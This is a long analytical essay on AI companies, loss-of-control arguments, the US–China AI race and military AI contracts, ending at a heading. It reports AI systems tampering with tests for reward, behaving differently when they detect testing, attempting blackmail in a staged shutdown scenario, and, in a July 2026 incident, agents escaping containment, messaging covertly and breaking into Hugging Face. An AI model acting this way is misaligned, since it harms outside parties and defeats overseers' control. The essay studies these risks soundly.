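*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative commentary site HotAir, suggests that Amodei has another motive. It argues that he wants regulation that would depend on institutions tied to Anthropic's founders and investors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, sees a plan to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies". But HotAir's own summary of the proposal weakens its case, because government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing and could block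 Anthropic's models too.

The warnings have also set back Anthropic's work, at least by its own account. Amodei says the company is moving dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

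Independent tests can address only part of the charge. If they show that Mythos can break into well-defended computers, then Anthropic did not invent the danger. But Tech Trenches doesn't say that it did. Its complaint about the unverifiable delay would still stand, because a warning can be accurate and also good for the share price.

Better evidence on motive comes from before the 2025 announcements. The AI Lab Watch post argues that companies were then claiming their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, although their test results did not show this. By 2025, leading models were outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. If alarm were simply good advertising, the companies missed an obvious chance to use it. Denial may have been more useful at the time because it spared them the cost of safeguards, and incentives can change when a company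 is about to sell shares. Still, the record doesn't fit a standing policy of exaggerating the danger.

### When every company is the careful one

Any company can make the case that careful developers should be in front. If each believes it is more responsible than the others, each has a reason to lead, and they can end up racing even though none of them wants to. Within hours of Amodei's latest essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposals for limits.

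Amodei replies that the Race to the Top means showing that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. There is some evidence that competitors do copy them. When Anthropic committed in September to embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's), OpenAI promised to do the same. Zvi doubts that the trade is worth it, because Anthropic's example also pushes rivals to build superhuman systems faster, and he thinks the safety practices they copy are still far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei admits in a footnote to his essay that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a careful company could slow down somewhat and keep much of its influence.

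Some companies' claims to be careful are less empty than others', as the differences in their safeguards against biological misuse show. The embedded evaluators could make such comparisons easier, but Zvi reports that the companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

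## The view that the race to superintelligence is itself a race toward mass harm

Some critics could accept everything the developers say about their motives and still accuse them of racing toward mass harm. The companies openly pursue systems more capable than people, nobody can yet guarantee control of such systems, and one that escaped control might kill on a vast scale. On this view, the danger exists even when the company building the system is careful.

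Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, whoever built it. The Future of Life Institute, led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it.

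*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a more guarded academic case. It warns that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to a rival or start a war, as in older arms races, and that humanity could also lose control of the AI. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond the best human minds, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

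### From training to loss of control

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's attempts at a task so that it makes similar attempts more often. The reward stands in for what the developer wants, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. If a company rewards a model for code that passes a set of tests, the model can earn the full reward by writing good code or by tampering with the tests.

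A model's good behaviour is weak evidence about its goals, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Testing may not reveal such a mismatch in a model, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

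A mistaken goal becomes dangerous because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. A very capable system would therefore have reason to gather power and resist shutdown, even if it had no hatred of people and no consciousness. Stephen Hawking compared such a system to a hydroelectric engineer who floods an anthill without disliking ants. Trying to switch it off might not work, since a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on.

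Mass death follows only if the system's aims conflict with human survival and it can overcome whatever people do to stop it. Supporters of the argument disagree about how likely that is. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain, while Rendall and colleagues say that none of this is certain. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such a system need not be superintelligent or lethal.

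Tegmark and colleagues tried to measure part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games and estimated how often the supervisor would succeed against a model 400 Elo points ahead. (In the Elo system, used to rate chess players, a player with that lead expects to take about 91% of the points.) The supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in each of the others. These results undermine the hope that a weaker model alone can supervise a much stronger one, but they aren't estimates of the chance of disaster, because a real company can use many safeguards at once.

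### What competition adds

According to Rendall and colleagues, building very capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They cite *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present a mathematical model of a race to build such AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and the chance that its system causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

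Suppose two teams have skills of 0.6 and 0.4, know each other's skill, and consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The weaker team loses nothing by cutting its safety almost to zero, which raises its score to nearly 0.4. The stronger team then has to cut its safety to about 0.2 to stay ahead, so it wins with an 80% chance of disaster. If both teams had chosen full safety, the stronger team would still have won, with no risk of disaster. Full safety becomes stable if each team considers losing to a safe rival only a fifth as bad as a disaster.

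In the model, safety only slows a team down, and finishing first decides the whole contest. Neither assumption is obviously true of companies that sell competing products and release new ones every few months. But the example shows how a race can make everyone less safe without changing who wins.

Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for all the others. A 2020 study they cite counted 72 projects to build human-level general AI, in 37 countries, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute also judged the best-known companies poorly prepared. In its summer 2025 grades, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, no company scored above a D for its plans to manage existential risk. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is hardly neutral.

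### Warnings on the record, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the heads of three leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but doesn't mention how likely extinction is or whose AI might cause it, so a chief executive could sign it in good faith while believing that the danger came mainly from competitors.

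Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed US officials on AI, spent more than a year on the State Department study, *Defense in Depth* (2024), and spoke to over 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of frontier developers. Gladstone called the risks of weaponised AI and loss of control "WMD-like" because of how bad the consequences could be. It proposed making it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

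Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt that proposal. The study carried a notice that it did not represent the US government's views, which the label "State Department report" tends to obscure. Many of its most alarming remarks came from unnamed laboratory staff, so readers couldn't judge how common such views were, and the study is best read as a record of what some insiders feared in 2023.

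Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is stronger evidence because it is a legal document about the company's own products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says this concern exists inside the company too, and adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

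The passages about oversight are more specific. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could damage the work meant to catch it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft in which Anthropic called models' awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also admitted its models' abilities may grow faster than it can develop and check safety measures for them.

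Anthropic went much further than it had to in listing risks in its prospectus, although the length of a risk section proves little, since lawyers list many dangers to protect companies from lawsuits. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors, against 38 for SpaceX, even though SpaceX owns a frontier developer and also launches rockets.

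Some press coverage blurred the difference between what models have done and what they might do. Mills reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes the warning as being about future systems. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the existing cases came from staged tests, like the best-known one from May 2025, in which a Claude model tried to blackmail people it expected to shut it down.

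In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi complains that Anthropic played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He also says that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic lists this practice as a hazard because a flawed model could pass its flaws on to later ones. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, CBS News quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". If Zvi has read the plan correctly, that's a fair description. Anthropic would be pressing ahead with something it considers dangerous because of what its competitors might do.

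Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the market will reward trustworthy AI. If that's right, Anthropic can work on safety without losing the race. But it calls the returns on safety spending uncertain. According to Wang and Soni, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People who fear a loss of control often cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape the networks meant to contain them.

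METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times describes the agents as looking for answers to a test, but METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

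The incident reflects badly on OpenAI's control of its systems. Its barriers failed, the agents worked together when they shouldn't have been able to communicate, and the victim went public before OpenAI knew what had happened. The incident also fits part of the theory, because a narrow aim (a better score) led to behaviour that OpenAI had forbidden. Rendall and colleagues cite it only as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

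The break-in at a software-sharing site doesn't show that OpenAI wanted agents that would attack outsiders, or that the agents wanted power for its own sake. The agents were already in a hacking exercise, so hacking was the obvious method to try, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. Causing mass death would also take far more than a break-in. A system would have to disable something that keeps large numbers of people alive, or help make a weapon, and then prevent anyone from stopping it in time.

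Anthropic has had similar failures on a smaller scale. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If the company is right, that is reassuring about the models' motives, but not about its ability to contain them.

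According to Mint, Amodei warned in September that within a year, or even six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. This is a forecast, and nothing the agents did in July came close to it.

### What the sceptics say

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the loss-of-control argument wrongly equates intelligence with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system can do only as much damage as its access allows, and that people decide how much access to give it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. In the meantime, they argue, companies can use the methods that already make other dangerous systems safer, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdown. They also think a system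 that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

The July break-in is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view because the agents took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI's isolation was poor and that better security would have stopped the agents. They may well be right, but OpenAI is one of the world's leading developers and was testing for exactly this skill, so it is hard to be confident that less expert companies will do better. Their point about small jobs is also somewhat weaker if models can recognise a test, since a system might then behave well until the stakes were high.

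Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text and, he thinks, lack a working understanding of the physical world. If he's right, superintelligence is further off than the companies claim. But the loss-of-control argument would also apply to whatever replaced language models, including the systems LeCun would prefer to build. A model also doesn't need human-level ability at everything to be dangerous, and OpenAI's agents only had to be good at hacking.

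Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that these models are unreliable and reason poorly. An unreliable system can do a lot of harm if people put it in charge of something important. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though people sometimes count him among those who dismiss the danger. More recently he has also doubted the business, and Zvi quotes him as saying there isn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections.

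Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls the laboratories' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. But he also said that if the labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Nvidia sells the labs their chips, so Huang has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but his condition is stricter than anything in the labs' own policies.

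James Fearon, a political scientist, asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to someone who dismisses superintelligence out of hand, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is coming, since plenty of things that were hard to imagine never happened.

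### Whether the companies are building it "for" mass harm

The scientists of the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb to destroy cities. Some of them also worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said years later that he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Nobody would say they built the bomb to ignite the atmosphere. Similarly, AI developers are not building AI to cause extinction. An AI that killed its makers and their customers would be a failure by any standard the companies hold, so "building a system for mass harm" is the wrong description.

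The companies compare badly with the physicists, though. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even the lower figure is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The numbers differ in kind, because the physicists could do calculations about nuclear reactions, while Amodei is offering a personal judgement about the whole field. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also gives a high estimate, a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill humanity within a decade.

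Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes Coxon, who accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" when he left Anthropic. That is more accurate than calling them weapon-makers, because developers can take this risk while sincerely hoping for a good outcome. It is also a serious charge, because everyone else shares the risk and most people never agreed to it.

Anthropic's defence of its "calculated bet" depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls humanity's passage to this power "inevitable" but doubts that human institutions are mature enough to handle it. The defence is awkward because Anthropic's own work makes superintelligence more likely to arrive soon.

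## The view that states are racing, and the reply that the race is a story

When AI developers say that powerful AI is coming anyway, they usually have China in mind as the rival. If the United States and China are in a race that one of them must win, an American company that slows down might let a government it trusts less than its own get a dangerous technology first. Without such a race, the companies would lose one of their best reasons for hurrying.

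Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work, could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake, and he wanted a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and power capacity. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he then started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

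That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense.

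But the administration seems to mean a different race from Aschenbrenner's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. That is a contest for market share, which a country could win without threatening anyone or lose without being conquered.

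### The idea of a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner's version rests on what Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, called a decisive strategic advantage: a lead big enough to let its owner achieve "complete world domination". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out how a country is supposed to get one:

1. AI takes over the work of AI research, so the country with the best systems also improves them fastest. A lead of a few months then grows until nobody can close it.
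2. The leader puts its AI to work on weapons. Suggested results include new weapons of mass destruction, huge drone swarms, cyber-attacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and missile defences that make nuclear deterrence useless.
3. The leader can now disarm its rivals cheaply, or threaten to, and forbid them from building AI of their own.

Aschenbrenner believed such an advantage would hold even against countries with nuclear weapons. Once it was clear that America would win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on who could build the technology.

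This is the mainstream argument for building AI that comes closest to the accusation that developers are racing to build systems for mass harm. Anyone who accepts it wants superintelligence at least partly for the power to defeat other countries' armed forces. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains a milder version, in which democracies turn superior AI into "a durable advantage" and offer other countries AI's economic benefits if they give up competing. He would clearly prefer that nobody had to fight, but a hostile state that gives way to such a lead does so partly because of what the democracies could do to it.

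All three steps are open to doubt. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads haven't lasted so far, but it isn't conclusive, because the theory predicts that gaps will widen only after AI has taken over the research. A second objection, made in Lawfare, is that others quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so a country that races ahead also speeds up its competitors. That might remain true even after AI takes over the research. The leader would also have to turn its better software into working weapons, and then trust them enough to bet that no enemy missile would get through.

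The idea is dangerous even if it's wrong, because a government that expects a rival to gain total dominance has a reason to attack first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the main risks of a race. Some strategists want to make a milder form of this threat official. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it.

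### The argument that China isn't racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the race for a decisive advantage "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely, but he denies that China is trying to gain such a lead first.

In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. Chinese policy aims to spread AI through the economy, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They conclude that the race to AGI is real but is between US companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

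Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

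These sources are less independent than they look. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh too, and they also find that China isn't obviously behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They qualify this with "at any rate in public", which matters because a government with a secret programme probably wouldn't announce it in an economic plan.

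The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. China may also be holding back because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to justify betting everything on scale. If that is the main reason, China might start racing as soon as it had enough of both, and American supporters of chip restrictions could reasonably say that their policy was working.

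China's chip purchases give some support to the view that the race is a story, and this evidence doesn't depend on published plans. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy with a US licence. A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the rest would presumably want every H200 it could get. China seems to care more about building its own chip industry, although it may also distrust American hardware. It would also be odd for Washington to license these sales if it believed in a winner-takes-all race.

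### Race talk as an argument against rules

American companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. That year, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the US fall behind. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to support requests as different as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

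According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies that sell to the military also used the story of a race to argue for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. Palantir also pressed for a larger military AI budget. Both companies won large contracts in this period, and the Defense Department's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused the increase, because the department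 had its own worries about China.

Companies don't always invoke the race to argue for looser rules. Anthropic has used the danger from China to argue for tighter export controls on chips. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, has argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The two companies draw opposite policies from the same rivalry, and each policy suits the company proposing it, so outsiders can learn very little about China from their statements.

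Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, leaves open whether the race is real and asks whether giving up regulation would help a country win it. He argues that this "Regulation Sacrifice" makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down a lot, and if a faster, less regulated industry makes the country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

His evidence is weakest on the cost of rules. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, and he credits emission standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Carmakers could sell cleaner cars, but a laboratory that spends months testing a model may just lose that time. Some precautions are also expensive, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses extra computing power.

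He is more persuasive about security. A model that helps people make biological weapons endangers the country that built it along with everyone else, and so does a model that nobody can control. Beating China to such a system would not protect Americans from it. This argument holds whether or not China is racing, so it is a more direct reply to Aschenbrenner than the claim that the race is a fiction.

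### Whether racing would pay

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede a lot to their opponents. For much of the paper, they accept that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner a decisive advantage. They describe the choice as someone who favours racing would see it. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to one country, and only their order matters.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
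|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2. If both had held back, each would have got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the table leaves out most of the danger. Besides preventive war and loss of control, a race could let whoever owns the AI use it to dominate everybody else. It could also produce a series of smaller disruptions that together cause societies to collapse, or lead people to gradually hand over power to machines.

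Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. A country now does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0), so its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also argue that countries can influence each other's choices through cooperation or deterrence. Writing in 2025, they believed that no race to AGI was under way.

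A country can safely hold back only if it can tell whether its rival is doing the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors solved a similar problem under a Cold War missile treaty. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No equivalent test can show beforehand what an AI model might do.

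### What the armed forces are buying

China's economic plans contain little about its army, so purchasing records are a better guide. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that People's Liberation Army (PLA) units and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and software to predict when equipment would fail.

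These records are now old, and the centre was not neutral, since people who had worked there helped to design the Biden administration's export controls. But contracts are stronger evidence than speeches, and China was evidently buying military AI on a large scale while its civilian planners were talking about AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

The PLA has also taken an interest in commercial language models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Papers and tenders show what an army wants to try, which may be very different from what it can use in a war. The Llama case also shows how hard it is to keep a lead in AI, because Meta, an American company, had let anyone download the model.

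The US has spent more openly. In August 2023 the Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the aim was to overcome China's advantage in numbers. For the 2026 fiscal year the department gave autonomous systems their own budget line for the first time and requested $13.4 billion for them. Replicator closely fits the definition of a race, because the US was speeding up in response to what China had.

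Most of this money is for drones and other vehicles, which need different software from the general models that frontier developers train. General models matter more in command systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US programme called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and weapons across all the armed services and uses AI to interpret the data for commanders. Its strategy includes linking it to the systems that control nuclear weapons, so commanders might see a nuclear crisis partly through AI summaries.

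Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Those models are now outdated, and no real lives were at stake. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a later study of 12 newer models, in which stronger reasoning did not remove the problem.

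Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think smaller conflicts probably push the great powers to develop military AI faster, by showing what works in battle and spreading that knowledge. They say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. They add that they are judging only the direction of the effect, not its size.

The US and China are both building up AI for their armed forces, and the US at least has said it is responding to China. This is ordinary military competition. Neither Replicator nor the Chinese contracts show that either government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and most of what they are buying falls far short of a weapon of mass destruction.

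### What has come of the dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet for the talks by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

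The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But it also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control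 AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That sentence doesn't mention armed forces. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement would require little. It would not cover smaller operations, and its rule that a person must be involved does not specify how much that person has to know. Officers reviewed and approved the strike on the school in Minab, so the rule would not have prevented it. In 2024 Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, a narrower but clearer promise.

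The talks are weak evidence about whether the two countries are racing. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while continuing to build them, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The incident channel could still be valuable, because if an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might take it for an American attack unless someone could quickly explain what had happened.

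### How a false story can produce a real race

Suppose that neither the US nor China is racing to superintelligence, but American officials wrongly believe that China is. In the second version of the payoffs above, the US should then race. It spends more, drops rules that might slow its companies and cuts off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials see this and correctly conclude that the US is racing. Now China should race too, which seems to confirm what the Americans believed. Fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union contributed to an American build-up in much the same way around 1960.

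There are signs that this process has begun. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the Trump administration published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. US chip restrictions have given China another reason to build its own supply. But the process isn't complete. If it were, Chinese buyers would probably be ordering more H200s. It can also reverse, since a country that sees its rival hold back has less reason to race.

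The people who describe a race need not be lying. Wang may sincerely have believed his figure for Chinese spending, though it also helped Scale AI sell to the military. American contractors have a reason to exaggerate the threat from China, but the PLA's purchases are real whatever they say.

Evidence that states are competing to build military drones does not prove that they are racing to build more capable general AI models. Chinese military drones are a good reason for the US to build defences against drones, and perhaps drones of its own. They are a much weaker reason for OpenAI or Anthropic to train a more capable general model before knowing how to control it, because there is little public evidence that China is hurrying to build one first.

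## What the companies have agreed to build for armed forces, and what they have refused

As with China's army, contracts are a better guide than published principles to what AI companies will do for the American armed forces. The US Department of Defense made a series of deals with frontier developers in 2025 and 2026. The government keeps most of the wording secret, but a records lawsuit, a prize contest and a public dispute with Anthropic have revealed some of it.

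### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, though the department may have spent far less. The office wanted "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work. These are systems that carry out a series of tasks without a person prompting each one.

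The more than 400 pages of records that Biddle obtained show that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

The deals were more like partnerships than ordinary software sales. The department could give the companies test data, its plans for using AI, and briefings on missions and threats. In return, the companies would explain what their models could do, comment on the department's AI strategy and join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis without moving troops. Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief officials on how America's adversaries use it.

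The department hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That complicates the companies' claim that dangerous skills are an unintended result of general training, since a company that adjusts a model to do better on an army's own problems is adding some skills on purpose. How much this matters depends on the skills. Refinement could mean better translation of intercepted messages or better drone tactics, and the released pages don't show which the department got.

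An amendment dated 27 February 2026 expanded OpenAI's agreement to let the company place its engineers inside the armed forces, including in the combatant commands that run American military operations. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. But the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the missing section doesn't show that they work without oversight.

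### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

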